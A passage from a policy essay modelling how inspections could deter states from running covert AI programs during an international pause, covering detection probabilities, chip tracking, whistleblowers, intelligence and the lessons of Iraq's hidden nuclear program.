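p ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

This is the threshold from the two-by-two inspection game, with a gain of 0.7 from hidden cheating and a loss of 1.5 from being caught.

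If findings come at an average rate of m per month, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The follower's window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so a 32% chance requires m = 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a cheat.

### Deterrence without reassurance

A country that tried a secret advance against this level of monitoring would succeed 68% of the time. The inspectors deter it only because a 32% chance of losing 1.5 outweighs a 68% chance of gaining 0.7. If a government valued a breakout at 3.5 instead of 3.2, deterring it would take a 40% chance of detection. Inspectors who had planned for 32% would not deter that government and would probably not catch it.

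According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, verification is meant to deter violations with a credible threat of discovery and to build confidence by demonstrating compliance, but these two purposes can conflict. Monitoring at the 32% level serves the first purpose much better than the second. Suppose a country thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is already cheating. After a full window without a finding, that estimate should fall only to about 15%. Suspicion on this scale can matter, as the sharing threshold showed.

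Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. It would cost each country 5.2, more than twice what cooperation is worth.

### What the members will pay for

Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than an open race, so monitoring is worthwhile only if m is at most 1.5/27 = 0.056. At the start of the pause the countries need m = 0.032, which costs each of them 0.86 and leaves each with 1.64, compared with 1.0 in a race. Monitoring therefore uses up more than half of the gain from cooperating. Even at the maximum m, the countries would have only a 49% chance of finding a secret advance in time.

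Inspectors with less time need a higher rate of findings to reach 32%. With the most monitoring the countries will buy, inspectors need 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, more monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

The cost of 27m covers only resources. Governments may also object to showing a rival the inside of their data centres, which would lower the limit further.

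### Why the window shrinks

The follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. It advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ (delta) the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks by a + δG per month. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because the follower has less left to copy.

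If a stays constant, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A follower that had been keeping pace with the leader was G/(a + δG) months behind, so the catch-up time is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times the lag. If diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the catch-up time is about twice the lag, so a six-month lag takes about a year to close.

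These inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Kyle Chan similarly put the lag at "several months or more" in written testimony to the US House select committee on China. The one-year estimate is a judgement that nobody can test unless a leader stops.

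During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A secret program that starts in month 24 therefore begins with four times the research speed of one that starts on the first day, and both have to reach the same frozen frontier.

| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
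|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last column falls below 1.0, the value of an open race, in month 18.9. After that, the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement, although neither has broken it and the gap between their models is the same as on the first day.

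A fixed deadline for inspectors would therefore fail. Suppose a treaty required them to find any secret program within a year, which is just quick enough at first. A program that began in month 12 would overtake the leader after 8.6 months, so inspectors could find it after ten months, within the deadline but too late.

AI Futures Project calls compute that builds up in this way "dry tinder" because it could lead to a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolves. The group's plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, about three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example.

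The window shrinks more slowly if compute grows more slowly. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in 2025 that growth would soon slow, as larger projects took longer to build and investors became more cautious. A treaty that limited new data centres would also help a pause last longer, but Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed and doesn't model one.

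A shared project faces this problem mainly when it pauses. In Gan's simulations, the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability, so a leader can stay ahead of a racing follower indefinitely by putting a little under 1% of its compute into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. At that minimum, its lead shrinks until it has almost no time to respond, but with 5% it always keeps at least 4.5 months. Slowing down could therefore leave a shared project safer from covert programs than stopping, though being able to stop at a dangerous moment is one of the main reasons to have a shared project.

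### What a larger share changes

In this game, a larger share of a joint project would raise the payoff from cooperating. Suppose pooling is worth an extra 0.2 to each country, perhaps because neither has to pay for work the other has already done. Cooperation is then worth 2.7. If a country that secretly won control of the technology would no longer care about its share, a breakout is still worth 3.2, and the detection probability needed to deter it falls from 32% to 23%. If an undetected cheat also keeps its larger share, as in the sharing threshold, a breakout is worth 3.4 and the required detection probability is 29%.

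The larger share also makes members willing to spend more on inspections, because each now gains 1.7 instead of 1.5 by cooperating. The sharing threshold leaves out the cost of inspections, so it does not include this benefit. With both effects, the members need a window of 5.5 months if an undetected cheat keeps its share, and the agreement lasts until about month 25. If a breakout stays at 3.2, they need 4.1 months, and the agreement lasts until at least month 31.8.

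This works only if pooling creates something extra to share. If the project took 0.2 from the follower and gave it to the leader, the follower would be harder to deter and less willing to pay for monitoring, and the agreement would end in about month 11. Taking 0.2 from the leader and giving it to the follower would not help either, because although the follower would be easier to deter, the leader would pay less for monitoring, and the agreement would end in about month 18. Both figures assume that an undetected cheat keeps its share. A project with unequal shares could recover some of this loss by charging members for inspections in proportion to what they gain. If the leader had the larger share, this would extend the agreement from month 11 to about month 15.

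### Other changes to the agreement

Gan varies the inputs one or two at a time. The table shows the last month in which the countries could support the agreement.

| Change | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Countries need one month to respond to a finding | 14.8 |
| Countries need two months to respond | 10.9 |
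| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower does more of its own research, and diffusion supplies 41% of its progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
| Leader expects 55% of control in an open race | 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60% of control in an open race | 2.9 |

The model stops applying after month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a secret program could catch up. At twice the baseline cost of monitoring, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months they have on the first day.

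Each month that governments spend deciding how to respond to a finding shortens the agreement by about four months. A project's members could save some of this time by agreeing on a response before anyone cheats.

An agreement is harder to reach when the rivals are more alike. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, and an agreement would become possible again.

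When two countries have equal capability, a secret advance puts one of them ahead immediately, so Gan asks how large a lead would have to be to matter. If a lead of six months' progress at full speed is enough, the two countries can't support an agreement at all. If it takes 12 months of progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

A member that took the project's methods home would be closer to this case than to a follower six months behind. Keeping know-how inside the project therefore gives inspectors more time, and it also makes a covert program less valuable. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the window at the start from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter instead, as chip restrictions might, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

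Cooperation is safer if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In simulations, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5, if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%. Matching would be easy to arrange in a shared project, since members would already be paying for the same research.

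### When the threat to resume racing is empty

Monitoring deters only if a country would really respond to a finding. When inspectors catch its rival, a country can resume its own program and get 1.0, or keep waiting and get 0.6. It has already paid for the monitoring, so that cost doesn't affect the choice. Gan shows that resuming is better if

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is what the country recovers by racing, which is the chance that the race ends without a catastrophe (1 − p₂), times its share of control (χ), times the value of control (Z). The right side is the extra cost of racing over waiting (c − d), plus the extra risk that two racing countries create compared with one (p₂ − p₁) multiplied by the value of survival (Y). With the numbers above, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the threat is credible.

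If the chance of catastrophe in a race were above 53% instead of 40%, with everything else the same, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to let the rival win than to race. The rival could work this out in advance, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

Some forecasts of AI risk are that high. AI Futures Project uses an illustrative 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development goes at full speed. In Gan's simulations based on that figure, a race that starts on the first day of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the threat to resume racing isn't credible. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The countries can then support an agreement until month 10.4, but not when the pause begins.

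Lower risks cause a different problem. If the risk in a race is 28%, the threat is credible from the first day, but a pause prevents less harm, so it is worth less to the countries. At the baseline cost of monitoring, they can sustain the agreement for only a few days. At half that cost, they can sustain it until month 5.3.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about high risk. In their model, two companies can hide new capabilities for a fixed time. At intermediate risk, the companies can sustain restraint only if that time is no longer than some maximum, but when the risk is high enough, they can sustain it however long the capabilities stay hidden.

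The results differ because the two models assume different risks for a lone cheat. In Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case, racing ahead alone is so dangerous that a company prefers restraint even if nobody would retaliate. In Gan's game, a country that advances alone runs a much smaller risk than two countries racing, and it wins sole control, so it wants to cheat unless someone would retaliate. If a lone racer's chance of catastrophe were 34% instead of 20%, a breakout would be worth only 2.5, the same as cooperation, and the countries would not need any monitoring. How well an agreement works when risk is high therefore depends on how dangerous governments think a secret sprint would be for the country that tries it.

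A shared project could also respond without racing, by expelling the member and cutting off its chips. This threat might be credible even when a race would be too dangerous, but it would work only if the covert program still needed those chips.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the results are sensitive to both. If control were worth 2 instead of 4, a breakout would be worth no more than cooperation. If it were worth 8, the required chance of detection would rise to 50%, and the agreement would last about 11 months instead of 19.

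Roussel and colleagues allow the costs of winning a race to exceed the benefits, and a government that saw the race that way wouldn't need to be deterred. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the opposite view but illustrates it with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. These payoffs are in the same order as Gan's, but they give a required detection probability of 50%. The paper warns against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their order. That caution applies to the 32% too, since the order alone is consistent with any required probability between 0 and 100%.

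The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, inspectors make mistakes, and a government may learn of a covert program from a spy it can't reveal. If an honest country has a 10% chance of facing a false finding that sets off a race, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 32% to 39%. The agreement also becomes worth less to both countries, so they will pay less for monitoring. Together these effects raise the window they need from 6.9 months to 9.8, and the agreement ends in about month 8.

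Gan also assumes that the leader's window stays at 12 months throughout the pause, although the leader's compute is growing as well. If the leader's window shrinks in the same way, and a lead of 12 months' progress is decisive, the agreement ends in month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The game also covers only one round of decisions. Repeated rounds might make the agreement last longer, because countries that expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose by cheating.

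The most doubtful assumption is that a temporary lead is decisive. The follower's window closes when it overtakes the leader's frozen frontier, and the game treats this as a victory for the follower. In Gan's own simulation, the lead is brief. If the follower cheats from the first day and nobody notices for the full 36 months, it passes the leader, but then it has nobody to copy and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6.

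Gan therefore limits the result to cases in which a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state could use a few months' advantage to disable a rival's weapons or data centres before either side finished. If only finishing first mattered, a follower with these numbers would gain nothing from a secret program, and inspectors could concentrate on the leader. A secret program run by the leader would need 18 months to finish at the start of the pause, and about six and a half months by month 24.

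## How likely is a secret AI program to be found?

No inspector has ever searched for a covert AI program under a treaty, so nobody has measured p, the chance of finding one while the other members can still respond. Under the invented payoffs used to calculate the sharing threshold, p must be at least 45% to deter two equal members from running secret programs, and at least 82% to deter nine. The closest thing to evidence comes from two plans for slowing AI development, whose designers worked out how inspectors would find hidden chips.

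*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's plan. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and researchers count other chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would do the same work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

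The other is Plan A, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Both then let their companies improve AI at the same limited pace until 2040. Neither plan creates a shared project, but inspectors under either plan would face much the same search as inspectors for a shared project.

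The size of that search depends on the rule. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second. If a covert program's chips averaged a third of that speed, it would need about 100,000 of them running for a year to pass MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP. At the same speed, a cluster of 16 would take six years to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24, which is why MIRI can tolerate unregistered clusters of that size. (It would reach 10^22 in about three weeks, so even small owners could break the lower rule unseen.)

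### Chip records

Inspectors would start with chip records, because few companies design or make advanced chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. Auditors in the factories could follow each new chip to its buyer. To find existing chips, inspectors would visit the largest data centres and trace the rest through customer records. AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips this way.

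This figure is the share of chips that inspectors would locate. It is different from p, the chance that they would find a program running on the rest, which could be much higher or much lower. The missing 1.5% is a lot of hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate that the leading designers' chips add up to about 20 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of that is 300,000, three times what a covert program would need to pass MacAskill's limit within a year. In Plan A the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the same percentage would be 3 million. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A treaty that lets the world's stock of chips grow therefore has to keep raising the percentage its inspectors can account for.

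AI Futures Project also estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it well, it could acquire roughly 0.5% of the world's AI computing power (median, with an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4%) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The 98.5% figure is thus close to a bad case for the inspectors. The team thinks an American diversion could be about as large but has studied it less.

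These estimates describe a system that doesn't exist yet, and existing American export controls have performed worse. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled total appears in neither.

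Outsiders are also unsure of the total. ChinaTalk puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range spans 3 million, thirty times the size of a program that MacAskill's limit would forbid. Inspectors under a treaty would have factory records and access to sites, which ChinaTalk and Epoch AI lack, and many of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that they could visit. But the smugglers were mostly evading a foreign government's rules, whereas a member running a secret program could use its own customs service, police and courts to help hide the chips.

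Even a perfect record shows only where a chip went, so inspectors need other methods to learn what it is doing there.

### Power and buildings

A program of 100,000 chips is hard to hide in one place. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, it would draw 140 megawatts, more than the average power use of 100,000 American homes. Newer chips would need less power for the same computing, but the site would still need substations, cooling equipment and a large building, all of which satellites can photograph. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast discussion of Plan A, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare.

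That figure describes owners with no reason to hide. A government that expected inspectors could put its chips underground, or beside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. In one branch of Plan A, China builds a covert program under a hydroelectric dam, and AI Futures Project concludes that it would probably fail, mainly because it has too few chips. Power use and satellite images are most useful for ruling out large undeclared sites. They reveal little about a member that diverts computing time inside a declared data centre, which is expected to use power.

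A member could also avoid having a large site by spreading its chips over many small ones and training a model across the internet. MIRI's original treaty already banned this, because it counted any chips that worked together as one cluster. But an inspector who found a single small site would have had no way to tell that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore also requires a cluster to register if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory built into AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing power is below the old limit.

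By MIRI's estimate, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way and requires five times as many sites. The estimate is approximate because it comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried. Still, it shows how closing one route can make a secret program easier to detect in another way. Tens of thousands of small sites all need technicians to set them up and maintain them, and any of those technicians might reveal the program.

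### Inspecting declared sites

At a declared data centre, inspectors have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. The simplest distinction is between training a new model and running an existing one, called *inference*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. The layers draw on security features built into the chips, taps on the network that connects them, other sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence.

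Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first, because remote methods are still at an early stage and an owner could refuse to install the necessary software. They also want inspectors to check that permitted medium-sized runs use only approved training methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research elsewhere, so this is one of the few checks at a declared site that could expose an undeclared one.

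Inspectors can verify important claims without seeing everything. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes schemes in which the two sides agree on a short list of claims that outsiders can check, while the owner keeps its model weights, training data and customer data private. The tools include power monitors and a procedure by which a machine proves that it has erased its memory, leaving no room there for a hidden program. Monitoring inference could also hinder a covert program, which could not easily use the best legal models to speed up its own research without someone noticing.

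Estimates of when these tools will be ready depend on what they must be able to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, but others would require major investment. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment in Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox estimate an initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. The equipment seems unlikely to use up half of the gain from cooperating, as monitoring does in Gan's model, but this estimate excludes the cost of searching for undeclared sites.

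The most recent assessment is more cautious. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published in November, group the methods into those based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. They find that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that officials and companies will have to do more research and testing to identify arrangements acceptable to both countries. They also treat turning a broad goal into specific, checkable claims as a separate step. "No unregistered cluster exceeds 16 H100-equivalents" comes closer to such a claim than "No member runs a frontier program", but verifying it means searching a whole country.

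A treaty signed today would therefore begin with on-site inspectors and paper records, and add automatic monitoring later. Inspection would be weakest in the first year or two, just when a member that had diverted chips in advance would be setting up its secret program.

### Whistleblowers

A covert program needs people who know what it is for. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections alongside software and hardware checks, and warns that developers' own reports can't replace outside oversight. MIRI's proposed treaty would offer rewards and safe harbour to researchers who report illegal work.

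If each person who understands the program has one chance in a thousand of reporting it in any year, whatever the others do, then the chance that someone reports it rises with the number of people who understand it.

| People who know | Chance of a report within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 500 | 39% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 99% | Almost certain |

The rate is invented, and the true one would depend heavily on the country. A government can choose loyal staff, watch their families and tell most of them a false story about their work, so a program employing 5,000 people might have only 50 who could expose it. Their decisions to speak out are also linked. If they all believe that another state is cheating, or all fear the same police, each is more likely to stay silent when the others do. Whistleblowers would be most useful for detecting programs in open societies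 and least useful where governments punish leaks severely.

A report also has to convince the other members. A technician at one small site in MIRI's distributed network could describe some chips and an internet connection, and the member could say the site was a university laboratory. The inspectors would need the right to make a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to a place they choose, to find the link to other sites before the member removed it.

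### Intelligence

National intelligence agencies could look for all of these signs at once, and for things inspectors never see, such as purchases through front companies and conversations between officials. Scher and colleagues advise states to start gathering this intelligence before any treaty takes effect, so that they have an independent estimate of each other's chips to compare with the official declarations. Early collection matters because AI Futures Project expects chips to be easiest to hide in the year before the deal.

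Members of a shared project would have very unequal intelligence capabilities, which makes intelligence a weaker safeguard. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would have the most capable agencies, about half of the data centres and the strongest temptation to race alone. American agencies might have a good chance of finding a covert program in Canada or the Netherlands, but those countries would be much less likely to find an American one. It would therefore be wrong to use a single value of p for every member, especially because the member that is hardest to watch also has the highest threshold. The other founders could reduce the gap by placing permanent inspectors in American data centres.

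Intelligence analysts also tend to suspect a program before they can prove it exists. AI Futures Project's range of 0.1% to 1.4% covers chips that China could take without leaving unambiguous evidence, so American analysts might well suspect a diversion of that size. Whether such a program counts as found depends on the standard of evidence the members have agreed on. If they require proof that would persuade a neutral country, p will be lower than if strong suspicion is enough to start a challenge inspection.

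A member designs its secret program to avoid detection, which can make several ways of finding it useless at once. Suppose chip records, power use, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence each had an independent 20% chance of exposing a program in a given year. Together they would have a 67% chance. If the member used old chips with no records, in a place where the power use looked normal and inspectors had no reason to visit, only whistleblowers and intelligence would remain, and the chance would fall to 36%.

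### Hiding chips, being found and winning

To win secretly, a member has to obtain chips unnoticed, keep the program running unnoticed, and then build something that changes the balance of power. The published numbers often cover only one of these steps, or the product of two, and readers can easily mistake them for p.

The range of 0.1% to 1.4% covers only the first step, hiding the chips. AI Futures Project says the estimate leaves out detection after the program has started. It thinks later detection is very likely for the program in its scenario, which has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, though it is more confident about the years close to 2040, when it expects better tools, such as reliable lie detectors.

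A member of the team, replying to a reader of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, estimated that a covert program would have around a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. This estimate combines the second and third steps, so p can't be worked out from it alone. If an undetected program were certain to reach that level in time, p would be 90%. If it had a one-in-two chance, p would be 80%, and if it had a one-in-five chance, p would be 50%.

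Another estimate, from a Plan A author's reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, is about a 20% risk that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other side to act. That includes programs that inspectors discover but can't stop, and it allows for the chance that neither government tries. The two estimates measure different events, and neither is a detection probability. The same reply gives about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040, so the team sees a covert program as the smaller danger.

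Separating the steps changes the sharing threshold, because the formula assumed that any undetected program brings the full covert gain G. If an undetected program succeeds only a fraction w of the time, the gain becomes wG. With the earlier numbers and a p of 50%, a member needs 41% of the project to stay honest if an undetected program is certain to succeed, but only 9% if it succeeds one time in five. With a p of 90% and certain success, the member needs 7%. Denying a covert program chips can therefore deter a member about as well as making the program likely to be found. A government with more confidence in its engineers would put w higher and need a larger share.

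The argument for a low w is that a covert program would have too few chips. The covert program described by AI Futures Project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. The reply to readers put the program's computing power at about a thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the deal. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a program on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that the hidden 1.5% of chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

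Under Plan A, the leaders stop about a year short of superintelligence and publish nearly all of their research, so one reader asked why a covert program would need more than ten years to do the last year's work. AI Futures Project answered that computing power is a key driver of progress, and that its plan tries to advance AI by adding chips, which inspectors can guard, instead of improving algorithms, which leak. However, one of the plan's authors attributes half of the progress to algorithms and data, and estimates that covert programs could use about 38% of all progress under full openness, compared with 7% if researchers worked in strict isolation. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert programs and that it remains very uncertain.

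### How long the inspectors have

A slow covert program also gives inspectors more time. The table shows how p grows with the response window if the chance of finding the program is the same every year.

| Chance of detection per year | 1-year window | 3-year window | 10-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 40% | 40% | 78% | 99% |

With a ten-year window, even mediocre inspectors could deter two equal members, and inspectors with a 20% chance of finding a secret program each year could deter nine. With the one-year window that Gan assumes at the start of a pause, even a 40% chance isn't enough to deter two. Much of the disagreement between Gan and AI Futures Project about covert programs therefore comes from their assumptions about the window. Gan's rival starts six months behind with large, open data centres, while AI Futures Project's cheat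 has a small stock of hidden chips and faces rivals that keep advancing. The cheat would probably have to replace worn-out chips during the decade, and each purchase would give inspectors another chance to find the program.

A p of 80% to 90% is plausible for a member that tried to reach the frontier on hidden chips alone, if the other members have good chip records from the beginning and act on what they find. That estimate relies on the designers of Plan A, who have an interest in its success. Without those records, Epoch AI's smuggling figures suggest that a state could hide several times as many chips, and a p above 50% would be hard to defend.

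Neither plan supports a high probability of detection, p, for a member that steals a copy of the project's best model and adapts it. Such a program might finish within months, so inspectors would have little time and few signs to look for.

### When training gets cheaper

All these estimates assume that a dangerous program needs a lot of chips. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. If the trend continued, the 100,000 chips needed to pass MacAskill's limit in a year would fall, for a model of the same ability, to about 11,000 after two years, about 400 after five, and 15 after eight, which is just under MIRI's registration limit.

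Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make a treaty's limits obsolete with little warning. Astral Codex Ten warns that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, no agreement between distrustful states will work, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

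MIRI would restrict the research itself, which is the most controversial part of its treaty. Inspectors would then have to use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find forbidden ideas, which need no buildings or power lines. Plan A instead relies on regulators to slow progress in algorithms, and its designers accept that published methods will reach covert programs. A reader of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asked whether a covert program might discover a design closer to the human brain that needed very little computing power. The reply from the plan's side was that such leaps seem rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success.

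Better algorithms let a secret program train with fewer chips, but how much this matters to a shared project depends on the program's goal. The project can use better algorithms too, so a member with a hundredth of the project's chips still has a hundredth after the next discovery. If the member gains only by getting ahead of the project, better algorithms don't bring it much closer. They help it far more during a pause, because the number of chips needed to reach the frozen frontier falls each year. They also help if a fixed level of ability is enough, for example to design a weapon. To rule that out, inspectors would need to lower the registration limit every year until it covered ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

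## What do past secret programs show?

Several states have secretly run programs they had promised not to run and were later exposed. Three cases most resemble the problem a shared AI project would face. Iraq worked on a nuclear bomb while international inspectors visited its declared sites. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after signing a ban that had no inspectors. Pakistan built centrifuges from designs that an engineer had taken from a joint European enterprise. The important facts in each case are what inspectors could see, how long the secret lasted, what ended it and what consequences the state faced.

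### Iraq's hidden enrichment program

Iraq belonged to the non-proliferation treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, to make material for a bomb. Most accounts say this effort began in the months after Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981. Inspectors noticed nothing, although some of the work took place at a site they visited. According to an account on ExportControls.info by a participant in the later inspections, the program was on course to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

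Iraq's program went unnoticed partly because it relied heavily on electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which uses magnets to bend a beam of uranium so that lighter and heavier atoms land in different places. The United States had used EMIS in the Manhattan Project and then dropped it as too inefficient. A state that wanted a few bombs at any price could accept the inefficiency, and few analysts were looking for such old technology. A member of a shared AI project might similarly build a covert program out of older chips that nobody had thought worth tracking.

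Iraq's secret nuclear program came to light because Iraq lost a war. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and was defeated, the UN Security Council required it to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors with much wider powers. On 27 April 1991 Iraq declared only material that the IAEA already knew about, according to the Federation of American Scientists' guide to the program. The first inspectors arrived in mid-May and found, according to the IAEA, that precise bombing had hit every important building at Tuwaitha. Iraq had meanwhile buried most of the EMIS equipment, dug it up again and moved it between sites by convoy.

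The second team traced the equipment to military camps, where guards refused several times to let the inspectors in. At one camp, a convoy tried to leave by a back entrance while inspectors waited at the front gate. The inspectors took photographs, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the Iraqi foreign minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General on 7 July and offered a description of the country's nuclear program, which he still called peaceful.

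That letter came only ten weeks after the false declaration, whereas the program had survived about ten years of routine inspections. The inspectors' new right to go almost anywhere explains much of the difference. But they also had aerial photographs and faced a defeated government, and a treaty can't guarantee either.

Iraq lost its secret nuclear program because it was exposed. In a January 2003 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA reported that by December 1998 it had built up a coherent picture of the program and dismantled it. The other consequences of exposure are hard to separate from those of invading Kuwait, because the UN imposed trade sanctions over the invasion and then made lifting them depend on disarmament. Iraq also could no longer convince others that it had stopped. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, largely over weapons programs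 that no longer existed. A shared project that caught a member running a secret program and later readmitted it would face the same difficulty, since the other members would interpret any ambiguous evidence against that member.

Iraq's decision to build secret facilities fits the prediction that a cheat will avoid whatever inspectors watch best. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full IAEA safeguards. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities instead. Iraq came closest to an exception when, after invading Kuwait, it began a rushed plan to extract bomb material from its inspected reactor fuel, but the war interrupted the work. By then Iraq may have thought it had little left to lose by being caught, and the sharing threshold predicts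 that deterrence fails in that case.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

Before 1991 the IAEA had very limited means of investigating suspected sites that a state had not declared. After Iraq's near success, governments drew up a model agreement in 1997 called the Additional Protocol, which a state signs in addition to its existing safeguards agreement.

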